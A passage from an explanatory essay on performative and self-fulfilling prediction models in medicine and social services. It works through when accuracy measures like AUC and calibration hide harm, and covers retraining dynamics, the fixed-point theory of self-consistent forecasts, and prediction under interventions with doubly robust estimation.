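| Six-month survival, fast-growing | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths among the 200 patients | 100 | 120 |
| Sensitivity (share of survivors with the higher score) | 60% | 75% |
| Specificity (share of deaths with the lower score) | 60% | 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Average squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 |

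When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Under the new policy, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow-growing tumours, and 80 of the 120 patients who die have fast-growing ones, so the AUC is about 0.71. Deaths in the fast group have risen from 60% to 80%, yet the model discriminates better than before. Its average squared error has also fallen, because outcomes in the fast group have become easier to predict. Patients in the slow group still have the side effects of a treatment that does not extend their lives.

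### Definitions and conditions

Van Amsterdam and colleagues write π₀ for the old treatment policy and π_f for the new one based on the model f. In these symbols, their condition for a self-fulfilling model is

AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀).

This is broader than the everyday meaning. A model that everybody ignores leaves the AUC unchanged, so it also qualifies.

They call a model harmful for a group of patients if that group has worse outcomes under the new policy than under the old one. For a good outcome such as survival, written Y = 1, and patients with feature x, this means

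p_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < p₀(Y = 1 | X = x).

For a bad outcome such as a heart attack, the inequality is reversed.

These results depend on a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is growing fast. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only the group with the higher score. The mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one of the two groups, so any harm to that group also makes the average outcome across all patients worse.

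In this setting, the AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group. Suppose a model predicts survival, and a hospital uses it to ration a treatment that helps everyone. The AUC will stay level or rise however many patients the policy harms, so a check for falling AUC would not detect the harm. Neither this result nor the conditions for harm depend on the model's accuracy on old records, so a high AUC in external validation does not guarantee that using the model will benefit patients.

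A change in AUC can still be informative to somebody who knows the old policy.

| What the model predicts, and whom the new policy treats | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; treat patients with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| A good outcome; treat patients with the best outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
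| A bad outcome; treat patients at highest risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome; treat patients at highest risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The AUC rises when the gap between the two groups widens. Either the group with the better outlook has improved or the group with the worse outlook has got worse, and we can tell which by checking whose treatment has changed from the old policy. In the radiotherapy case, the hospital used to treat everyone and still treats patients with slow-growing tumours. Only the care of patients with fast-growing tumours has changed, so a wider gap means those patients are doing worse.

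The last row of the table covers the most familiar use of risk scores in medicine. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 20% risk. A clinic treats the high-risk group, lowering that group's risk to 25%. The treatment prevents 15 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.62 to 0.54. A hospital that withdrew any model with an AUC below 0.60 would end a successful programme. Article 15's duty to keep accuracy consistent could create similar pressure to withdraw such models if regulators measured consistency by AUC alone.

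### How large the effect could be

Van Amsterdam and colleagues tested whether such cases need extreme assumptions by calculating outcomes for a wide grid of hypothetical settings. They varied the size of the high-scoring group, the old policy, the strength of the link between feature and outcome, the effect of treatment, and how much that effect differed between the groups. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by 0.4 to 2.5 in one group and by 0.16 to 6.25 in the other.

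Harmful self-fulfilling models did not require a very strong treatment or a large difference in how the two groups responded to it. They also occurred when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other. In some settings the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. This was still true among settings where the treatment was beneficial on average, which regulators normally require before approving a treatment.

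One scenario in van Amsterdam and colleagues' grid resembles the radiotherapy case, except that treatment multiplies the odds of survival by 2.5 in both groups. If a hospital treats everyone, 79% of the first group and 60% of the second survive. If it then treats only the first group, survival in the second falls to 38%, and the AUC rises from 0.61 to 0.71 if the groups are equal in size.

These calculations show that harm and a rising AUC can easily occur together. But the researchers chose the settings, and real treatments and policies may be distributed quite differently, so the calculations don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

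### Calibration raises an alarm, and retraining silences it

A hospital that checked calibration would notice that something had changed in the radiotherapy case. The model predicts that 40 of the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20 do. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

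Staff cannot tell from poor calibration alone what caused it. The hospital might be receiving sicker patients, or it might have withdrawn a treatment that worked. A beneficial policy can also cause poor calibration. In the heart attack example, the model predicts 40 heart attacks in the high-risk group and the clinic records 25. Staff also need to know whether outcomes improved or worsened, and whose treatment changed.

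The usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy case, the retrained model predicts 60% survival for slow-growing tumours and 20% for fast-growing ones. The hospital still treats only the slow group, so the next year's outcomes match these predictions exactly. The AUC is still 0.71, and the average squared error has fallen again, to 0.20. All three measures now look as good as or better than they did before the hospital used the model, but 20 more of every 200 patients die within six months. Recent records also no longer show that 40% of the fast group could survive.

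In the United States, a manufacturer can sometimes retrain a model without returning to the regulator, by agreeing a plan for future changes with the FDA in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes to an approved device that follow the plan need no further application if the device remains safe and effective. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to use such plans because they can bring model improvements to market sooner. A plan that judged updates only by their accuracy would permit the retrained radiotherapy model.

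Van Amsterdam and colleagues' theorem that a model calibrated before and after deployment changed no outcomes has a short proof. Each group's score equals its outcome rate under the old policy and also its rate under the new one, so the two rates must be equal. For patients with feature x, the difference between them is

(π_f(x) − π₀(x)) × (p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)),

which is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment. If the rates are equal, one of these two factors must be zero. For patients with fast-growing tumours, the original model gives (0 − 1) × (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.20, which is the 20-point fall in survival.

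The retrained model is calibrated before and after its own launch, so the theorem implies that launching it changed nothing. That is correct because the hospital was already withholding radiotherapy from the fast group. But the comparison starts from that harmful policy, so it cannot detect harm caused by an earlier version of the model.

The conclusion that a model calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions is too strong. If the hospital had instead used the original predictions to withdraw radiotherapy from the slow group, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. One hundred patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did not improve their survival. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, and a policy can help or harm patients in other ways.

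### When the old policy was mixed

The table linking AUC to harm can fail when the old policy treated some patients but not others, and real hospitals have rarely treated everyone or no one. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a good outlook and 100 with a poor one. Doctors used to treat half of each group, but now they treat everyone with a good outlook and no one with a poor one. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 60% in the good-outlook group and from 30% to 40% in the poor-outlook group, so the change in policy raises total survivors from 85 to 90.

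If the treatment instead raises survival from 50% to 60% in the good-outlook group and from 10% to 40% in the other, the same change in policy cuts the number of survivors from 80 to 70. The AUC rises in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the policy saved lives overall. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies, and models with many features, to future work. They recommend their table only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation.

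For models already in use, they suggest that regulators might sometimes require hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as accuracy. In the radiotherapy case, these records would show that hospitals went from treating all fast-growing tumours to treating none, and that survival then halved. That would be strong grounds for an investigation, though a simultaneous change in referrals or other care could have contributed. They therefore prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. For new models, they recommend methods that estimate what each treatment would do for a patient, instead of forecasts that assume patients will be treated as they were in the past.

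## The view that a prediction is correct if it holds once announced

Forecasts based on old records leave out their own effect on outcomes. One response is for forecasters to work out how people will react to each figure they could announce, and choose one that will still be right after those reactions.

### Morgenstern's doubt and the answers of 1954

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could not produce accurate economic forecasts, because any forecast authoritative enough to be worth publishing would change what businesses and consumers did, and so change the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two separate replies from 1954, one by Herbert Simon and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can,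 and asked when a public prediction will still come true. Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog.

Suppose 60% of voters support a candidate before any forecast appears. She loses one point of support to her opponent for every four points by which a published forecast puts her above 50%. A newspaper that publishes 60% will be wrong, because she will get 57.5%. If it publishes 58%, she will lose two points and get exactly 58%.

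If a forecaster announces p, the outcome that follows is R(p). The forecaster needs a fixed point, a figure for which p = R(p). At least one exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announced figure never makes the outcome jump. On a graph of R, the announced figure runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve starts on the left, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

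The proof shows that a public forecast does not have to defeat itself, but it does not give a way to find the right figure. To find it, the newspaper would have to know how voters react to forecasts it has never published. The 1954 papers dealt with a single figure about a whole market or electorate, whereas risk software gives each person a separate score, often seen only by a doctor or caseworker. The same reasoning applies to each kind of person, with R(p) as the share who would have the outcome if the software gave all of them a score of p.

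### A forecast that makes itself true

In a hypothetical school, 100 pupils look identical to the software that predicts dropout. Their teachers put less effort into pupils with higher risk scores, so if the school announces a risk of p, each pupil's real risk becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. If the school announces nothing, the effect is the same as announcing a risk of zero, and 20 of the 100 drop out.

The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. If the school announces 50%, then 50 pupils drop out.

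The school can reach this figure without knowing the formula by retraining its model every year. The first model learns from records that predate the scores, so it forecasts 20%. The school announces that forecast, and 32 pupils drop out. The second model therefore forecasts 32%, and after the school announces this, 39.2 pupils drop out on average. The third model forecasts 39.2%. Each retraining cuts the remaining distance to 50% by two fifths, so the forecast is within one point of 50% after seven retrainings.

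| Announced risk | Dropouts per 100 pupils | Gap between forecast and outcome | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 20 points | 0.200 |
| 20% (first model) | 32 | 12 points | 0.232 |
| 32% (retrained once) | 39.2 | 7.2 points | 0.244 |
| 39.2% (retrained twice) | 43.5 | 4.3 points | 0.248 |
| 50% (self-consistent) | 50 | None | 0.250 |
| 100% | 80 | 20 points | 0.200 |

The last column gets worse as the forecast becomes better calibrated. If q is the real risk after the announcement, the average squared error is

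q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and it is largest when q is 50%. The second part measures the gap between forecast and outcome. Retraining closes the gap, but it also pushes the pupils' risk of dropping out towards 50%, where nobody can predict well who will drop out. Substituting 0.2 + 0.6p for q gives an error of 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p², which is largest at p = 0.5, the only forecast that comes true.

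A low error is no better a guide to what the school should announce. Announcing 0% and announcing 100% both give an error of 0.20, but 20 pupils drop out in the first case and 80 in the second.

The example also shows how self-consistency differs from foresight. The first model had perfect foresight, because 20% is what would have happened without the scores, but it looks 12 points too low in the school's records. The 50% forecast matches the records, although it is 30 points too high when judged by foresight. The random scores in world B also came true, so they count as correct if a correct prediction is defined as one that holds once announced.

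### Stable models and optimal models

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, turned these ideas into a general theory in 2020. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the features and outcomes that people have once an organisation uses that model. They call D the distribution map. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every model. Their theory lets D(θ) vary with the model but assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it leaves out some realistic changes, such as staff gradually losing faith in a score.

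The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the error of the model's prediction for that person. The last column of the school table lists the performative risk of each announcement. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model only has to be the best fit to the data that its own use produces. If the school announces 50% and half the pupils drop out, no other single figure fits those pupils better, so 50% is stable. Announcing 0% would give a lower error, but on different data, because fewer pupils would drop out.

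An optimal model may give exaggerated forecasts. In an example from the 2020 work, predictions push the outcomes of two groups of people further in the predicted direction. Suppose the groups' rates would be 62% and 38% without this influence, and each percentage point between a forecast and 50% moves the real rate a quarter of a point in the same direction. The stable forecasts are 66% and 34%, and both come true. The optimal forecasts are 74% and 26%, although the real rates are then 68% and 32%. The exaggeration moves the two groups' rates further apart, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the average squared error from 0.224 to 0.221.

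The theory also states when retraining is sure to reach a stable model. The condition is

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change relative to a change in the model. The other two numbers describe the error measure. γ is the minimum amount it curves upwards as the model's settings move away from the best fit, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. If the condition holds, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast judged by squared error, γ/β is 1, so retraining converges whenever a one-point change in the forecast moves the real risk by less than one point. In the school, it moves the risk by 0.6 points. The 2020 work shows that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions fails. Its simulation combined real credit records with invented reactions by loan applicants.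 Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and never converged when they reacted very strongly.

Whether the stable model is also a good one depends on the strength of the influence, ε. The paper proves that stable and optimal models lie close together when influence is weak. For a yes-or-no outcome and squared error, the two forecasts differ by at most ε. They are therefore within 5 percentage points of each other when the influence is 0.05, but could be 60 points apart when it is 0.6, and in the school they are 50 points apart.

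Retraining can therefore converge reliably on the forecast with the highest error. If the pupils' risk had been 0.3 + 0.4p, the stable forecast would still have been 50%, but it would have had the lowest error. In examples like this one, with even odds at the fixed point, the stable forecast goes from having the lowest error to having the highest once the influence (the coefficient of p) passes 0.5, well before retraining stops converging.

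Stability is popular partly because an organisation can check it by retraining the model on the latest data and seeing whether it changes. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would react to every other model, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that finding the best model usually means exploring the whole distribution map. For the school, that might mean telling teachers that every pupil is certain to drop out, then counting how many do.

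Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, treat the stable model as a practical substitute when influence is moderate, and calculate margins of error for it. Errors accumulate because each model shapes the data that train the next one. With 100 pupils a year and a dropout rate of 50%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 5 points. By their formula, the retrained forecast would eventually vary by about 6 points, because 60% of each year's chance error carries over into the next.

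### Retraining when staff act to prevent the outcome

The school's forecast climbs steadily because the teachers' reaction makes high scores come true. But if a warning of 60% is self-defeating because it leads staff to prevent many of the cases, the retrained model gives a lower figure, staff relax, and cases rise again the next year.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, examine this pattern in scores that prompt doctors to intervene. A hospital's first model, ρ₀, estimates a patient's risk from the features X. Its replacement learns from patients whose doctors had already seen ρ₀, so it estimates

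E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

the average outcome when somebody has calculated the first score and passed it on. If the hospital then removes the first score, the replacement describes a situation that no longer exists.

In one of their examples, a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose the risk is 30% for patients who stay on the drug and 10% for those who stop. The first model detects the danger, doctors take 100 patients off the drug, and 10 are admitted. Analysts then train a second model on admissions recorded at the end of that year and patient features recorded at the start, when the patients were still taking the drug. The second model therefore gives patients on the drug a 10% risk. Doctors who rely on it leave the next 100 patients on the drug, and 30 are admitted. A third model would detect the danger again. Each model is correct about the year it was trained on but misleads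 doctors the following year.

The doctors' reaction here is all or nothing, but a gentler one can let the forecasts settle. If the real risk is 0.6 − 0.5p, where p is the announced risk, successive models announce 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, approaching 40%. Liley and colleagues prove that when higher scores bring stronger interventions and the reaction is smooth, there is exactly one fixed point, a score that holds once announced. If the curve linking each score to the next has a slope of −1 or below at that point, the forecasts end up alternating between two values unless they start exactly there.

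Even when repeated retraining settles on a forecast that holds once announced, patients may be worse off than they could be. In the gentler example, 40 of every 100 patients have the outcome when the forecast is 40%, which is correct, but only 30 did when the first model's incorrect forecast was 60%. The higher forecast led to extra care, which costs money, but Liley and colleagues show that repeated retraining does not generally lead to the fewest bad outcomes within a fixed budget either.

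Better modelling can appear to make predictions worse. Even if analysts improve their methods every year, the measured accuracy of each new model can fall because people have acted on the previous model's scores and so changed the data. A hospital could therefore decide to keep an inferior old model.

The paper's main suggestions are to model the interventions explicitly, specify them directly, or leave some patients without a score. It also considers keeping every old score in use and letting doctors respond to each new one as well. In a simplified version of this scheme, everyone's risk can move towards the same level, at which staff neither increase nor reduce care. Reaching that level may cost far more than a hospital can afford. The paper does grant that stable predictions have one practical advantage, because people are more likely to trust a model whose answers do not keep changing.

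### Calibrated forecasts exist whatever the reaction

Many organisations act only when a score crosses a threshold, so outcomes change abruptly at that point and there may be no forecast that holds once announced (no fixed point). Suppose an event always happens unless staff prevent it, and they prevent every case when the announced risk is above 50% and none when it is below. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% indefinitely.

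Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can escape this difficulty by announcing figures partly at random. As long as scores affect only outcomes and not people's features, it is always possible to find calibrated predictions efficiently, even if the reaction to them is full of jumps. His standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. For every test c on a chosen list, the predictions must satisfy

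|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where x is a person's features, p the prediction, y the outcome and ε a small tolerance. A test might equal 1 for girls and 0 for everyone else. The condition then requires that the predictions for girls match their outcomes on average, to within the tolerance. A longer list checks more groups and more ranges of scores. Computer scientists call this multicalibration.

The method learns by correcting itself:

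1. For each new person, it looks back at the errors in earlier cases, giving more weight to people with similar features and similar predictions.
2. It announces a figure at which those weighted errors cancel out. If they show that even the highest possible forecast would be too low, it announces 100%, and in the opposite case it announces 0%.
3. It records the outcome and repeats the process, keeping the prediction rule from every round.
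4. Once training is over, it picks one of the saved rules at random for each new person.

Nobody has to know the reaction R, because the errors already include its effects. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the training data.

In practice this may still take a lot of data. With 100 tests and a million people, one version of Perdomo's guarantee limits the quantity in the formula to about 0.021, with 95% confidence. The average forecast for a group that makes up a tenth of the population could still be off by as much as 21 percentage points. The actual error could be much smaller, but the million people would all have received scores from a system that was still learning.

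Perdomo then shows that such calibration can be of little value. In his example, everyone has the same features, and the outcome either happens or does not. If the announced risk is 50% or less, the real risk is one percentage point higher than announced. If the announced risk is above 50%, the real risk is one point lower. No single announcement comes true, since announcing 50% makes the real risk 51% and announcing 50.1% makes it 49.1%. But a forecaster who announces each of these two figures half the time predicts 50.05% on average, and the outcome happens 50.05% of the time. Moving the two figures closer together lets the forecaster pass any test that changes smoothly with the forecast.

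These forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcomes. Announcing 0% or 100% would have given an error of 0.01. Those forecasts contain no more knowledge about individuals, since they also give everyone the same figure. They score better because announcing them makes the outcome almost never or almost always happen.

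Almost everywhere on the scale, raising the announced figure by a point raises the real risk by a point. Yet an outside observer who compared the calibrated forecasts with the outcomes might conclude that the forecaster was excellent and had no influence. An AUC of about 0.5 would raise suspicion here, but the AUC in world B would not have. Meeting even Perdomo's strict standard is therefore not evidence of foresight.

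### True forecasts and worse outcomes

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin object that forecasters who aim for self-consistency treat their own influence as a threat to accuracy and forget what the forecast is for. By the standard of self-consistency, a self-fulfilling prediction is a success even when it does harm, and saving lives doesn't stop a self-defeating one from counting as a failure.

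They illustrate this with pneumonia. A model based on hospital records gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, because doctors had always sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors used the model to decide whom to admit, they would send these patients home, and more would die. A forecaster who wanted to be right would have to announce an intermediate risk, which would lead doctors to provide an intermediate level of care and produce outcomes that matched the forecast.

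Made-up figures show the drawback of this view. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die if admitted to intensive care and 25% die if kept at home. Doctors differ in how high a risk they require before admitting someone, so the share of patients admitted rises evenly from none at an announced risk of 5% to all at 25%.

| Announced risk of death | Patients in intensive care | Deaths per 100 patients | Does the forecast hold? |
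|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 25 | No |
| 15% | 50 | 15 | Yes |
| 25% | 100 | 5 | No |

The only forecast that comes true leads to 10 more deaths than the hospital had before it used the model, and the forecast that protects patients best is off by 20 points.

A self-consistent forecast can also perpetuate a bad outcome when a better one is possible. Zezulka and Genin report that, in Swiss administrative data, jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment were less likely to get places in the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. Suppose that 70 of every 100 such jobseekers would stay unemployed without training and 50 would with it, and that an employment office offers training only to people whose predicted risk is below 60%. A forecast of 70% then comes true because the jobseekers get no training, and a forecast of 50% comes true because they get it.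 A model fitted to data on jobseekers who got no training will start at 70%, and retraining will keep it there.

A defender of self-consistency can answer that the office should choose the better of its two true forecasts, since the requirement rules out only false ones. This is a good answer for the jobseekers, though the office would first have to discover the second forecast, which it would never find in its own records. The answer does not help the patients with asthma, for whom only one forecast comes true.

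The defender has a stronger case on honesty. Announcing 25% saves the most patients, but only while doctors believe a figure that the forecaster knows to be false. Zezulka and Genin themselves warn against predictions designed to steer the people who use them. They imagine caseworkers who notice that the scores have shifted and start adjusting for it, which undoes the intended effect. A self-consistent forecast can avoid this problem, because users who learn how the forecaster chose the figure still have no reason to correct it.

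Self-consistency also suits forecasts that nobody uses to ration care. As Liley and colleagues note, doctors can use EuroSCORE II, which predicts the risk of heart surgery, to inform patients without recommending for or against an operation. If hearing the figure affects a patient's recovery, the patient would presumably still want a figure that is accurate once they have heard it.

In the pneumonia case, a defender of this view could blame the admission policy instead of the forecast. If the hospital sent every patient with asthma to intensive care regardless of score, a forecast of 5% would be true and harmless. This is probably the right remedy, but the hospital could not have found it from the self-consistent forecast of 15%. It would need to know that 5 of every 100 such patients die if they go to intensive care and 25 of every 100 die if they go home, which is why Zezulka and Genin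 want systems to predict the outcome of each possible action.

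## The view that systems should predict what happens under each action

A doctor choosing where to treat a patient with pneumonia needs to know the risk of death in intensive care and the risk of death at home. An ordinary model gives a single risk, which depends on where doctors sent similar patients in the past. Zezulka and Genin favour predicting a separate risk for each action, which medical statisticians call "prediction under interventions". *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) recommends this approach for any model meant to guide treatment. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) also applies the idea to testing, by comparing a model's predictions with what would have happened under a stated action, such as no treatment, instead of with what did happen.

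### One score, several meanings

Let D equal 1 for a person who gets the treatment and 0 for a person who does not. The recorded outcome is then

Y = D × Y₁ + (1 − D) × Y₀.

An ordinary forecast estimates the average of Y, so it mixes the risks with and without treatment according to how often staff treated people in the past. Zezulka and Genin argue that staff making a decision will usually read "low risk" or "high risk" as a comparison of their options instead, which could mean any of four things. The percentages in the table are made up.

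| What staff may take the score to mean | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, whatever you do | 5% | 5% |
| Low risk, unless you intervene | 5% | 25% |
| High risk, whatever you do | 25% | 25% |
| High risk, unless you intervene | 25% | 5% |

A forecast of low or high risk describes what will happen if usual practice continues. Pneumonia patients with asthma have a risk score of 5% under usual care, but their risk would be higher if they were sent home. A doctor who reads the score as "low risk, whatever you do" sends them home. Caseworkers make the opposite mistake when they read a jobseeker's 70% risk of long-term unemployment as "high risk, whatever you do" and withhold training that might have helped.

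Zezulka and Genin also argue that predicting the risk under each action separately helps people who disagree about goals. Suppose training cuts the risk of unemployment from 70% to 50% for one group of jobseekers and from 40% to 35% for another. One official wants to help those in most need, and another wants each training place to prevent as much unemployment as possible. If they have only the scores of 70% and 40%, they will still disagree about whom to train. With all four figures, they can work out that 100 places would prevent 20 cases in the first group and 5 in the second, so both should choose the first. The example may be realistic, since the Swiss programmes tended to help high-risk jobseekers more.

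Predicting a separate risk for each action also limits what people can conclude from a death. For the ECMO patient described at the start, a system of this kind might report a 5% chance of survival without the machine and 30% with it. If the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies, the death fits the 5% figure but is no evidence about the 30% figure, so nobody can cite it as proof that ECMO would have been futile. However, a hospital that never gives ECMO to such patients will never find out whether the 30% figure is right.

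### How good care made asthma look protective

The asthma example comes from a real project of the mid-1990s that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One program learned readable rules from the records, including the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a true pattern in the data, because intensive care was so effective for patients with asthma that they died less often than others with pneumonia.

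The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because they had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. The logistic regression had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but the researchers could correct this by changing one number.

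Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on records of 14,199 of the patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Its AUC was about 0.86 on patients outside the training data, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Testing could not expose the problem because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive treatment.

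Their remedy is to delete the asthma term or have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it gives a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise similar patient, which may still be far below the real risk at home. Redrawing it replaces the data with an expert's estimate. Both fixes require someone to find the pattern surprising first. If good care had only cut a very high risk to an average one, the model would have shown no effect of asthma, and reviewers could easily have missed the problem.

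### Why it is not enough to tell the model about the treatment

Including the treatment among a model's inputs and predicting the outcome with it switched on and then off looks simple but can go badly wrong. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk based on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. They entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, and her predicted five-year risk was 15%. When they changed only the medication to "no", the predicted risk fell to 11%.

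Stopping the medication would probably not help her. People who take it are more likely to have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is missing from the model. This is *confounding*, in which something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is.

Training a model only on treated patients causes a similar problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that developed models for patients on ECMO. Every study used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it. Doctors may have chosen patients who seemed strong enough to benefit, so the predictions could be too optimistic for patients they would have turned down.

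Other developers ignore the treatment. QRISK3, which British GPs use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease. Its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during those ten years. A person can therefore have a low score partly because similar people in the data later took statins, and could be at higher risk without them. Van Geloven and colleagues call this the risk "under current care". They want developers to state the treatment assumptions behind a prediction and to use only inputs measured before the treatment decision.

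### Estimating the untreated risk from old records

Coston and colleagues developed their method for a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. They wanted to predict the chance of another report about the family within six months if nobody investigated. The records show this outcome only for the families that staff did not investigate, and those families differ from the rest.

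Researchers can correct for the difference by weighting. Suppose a county receives 200 calls, half of them about families with earlier reports.

| | Earlier reports | No earlier reports |
|---|---|---|
| Calls investigated | 80 | 20 |
| of which reported again | 20 | 1 |
| Calls not investigated | 20 | 80 |
| of which reported again | 10 | 8 |

Among the 100 families that staff did not investigate, 18 had another report. That 18% rate understates the risk for all 200 families, because most of the 100 had no earlier reports. To correct for this, researchers count each uninvestigated family 1/(1 − π) times, where π is the chance that staff would investigate a family of that kind. In the first column π is 80%, so each uninvestigated family counts as five, and the 10 new reports count as 50. In the second column each counts as 1.25, and the 8 reports count as 10. Without any investigations, 60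 of the 200 families (30%) would have had another report.

The choice of test can decide which model looks better. An ordinary model trained on these records gives the two groups risks of 30% and 9%, which match the recorded outcomes exactly. A model of the risk without investigation gives them 50% and 10%. This second model predicts 60 new reports, but the records show only 39, so it appears to overestimate risk when tested against recorded outcomes. Its predictions match the weighted figures exactly, though, and by that test the ordinary model underestimates the risk of the families that investigations helped most.

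Weighting relies on a good estimate of π. Coston and colleagues therefore combine it with a model of the untreated risk, in what statisticians call a *doubly robust* estimate. The formula is

average of [ s₀(x) + (1 − T)/(1 − π(x)) × (Y − s₀(x)) ],

where s₀(x) is the modelled risk without investigation for a family with features x, and T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 if they did not. The calculation starts from the modelled risk for everyone, then adds the weighted errors that the model made on the uninvestigated families. Suppose the model wrongly gives families with earlier reports a 40% risk. It predicts 40 new reports among the 100 families, and 8 among the 20 that staff left alone. There were actually 10 among those 20, an error of 2, which counts five times. Adding 10 to 40 gives the correct figure of 50. If the model had been right and π wrong, the average error would have been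 zero, and the faulty weights would have done no harm.

The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the action taken, and investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome.
- **Exchangeability.** The records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the risk without an investigation.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of family has some chance of not being investigated.

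Coston and colleagues tried the method on more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The ordinary model did better than the model of risk without investigation when both were tested against recorded outcomes, and there was no difference when they were tested only on uninvestigated families. On the doubly robust test, the model of risk without investigation did better. In a simulation where the researchers knew both outcomes for every case, the doubly robust test came closest to the truth, while testing against recorded outcomes ranked the worse model higher.

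Nobody knows the missing outcomes for the real families, so the researchers instead tested how well each model identified the investigated families from which the authorities later removed a child. The new model had an AUC of 0.62, while the ordinary model had 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. If the county investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, it would have included 73% of these cases using the new model and only about half using the ordinary one. This supports the new method only modestly, because an AUC of 0.62 is low and removing a child is itself a decision by the authorities, not a direct measure of danger.

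Neher and Wolfson (2026) also take this approach in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, using doubly robust estimates to search automatically for groups of patients whose risk a model gets wrong. Without these estimates, the search could pick out a group only because its members had received an effective treatment.

### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

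Weighting fails if staff follow a score so strictly that everyone above a cut-off gets the treatment and nobody below it does. A regression discontinuity design, like the one for missed school days, can still work in that case. Researchers have used one to study dropout warnings in Wisconsin schools.

The design also works when staff follow the cut-off only some of the time. Suppose doctors are supposed to offer a preventive drug to patients with a risk score of 20% or more. Of the patients scored just below 20%, 30% take the drug and 18% have a heart attack. Of those scored just above, 80% take it and 13% have a heart attack. Crossing the cut-off raises use of the drug by 50 points and lowers the rate of heart attacks by 5 points, so the estimated effect of the drug is

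−5 / 50 = −10 percentage points.

This is the effect on patients who take the drug only because their score is above the cut-off. It implies a risk of about 21% without the drug and 11% with it, if the drug works equally well for everyone near the cut-off.

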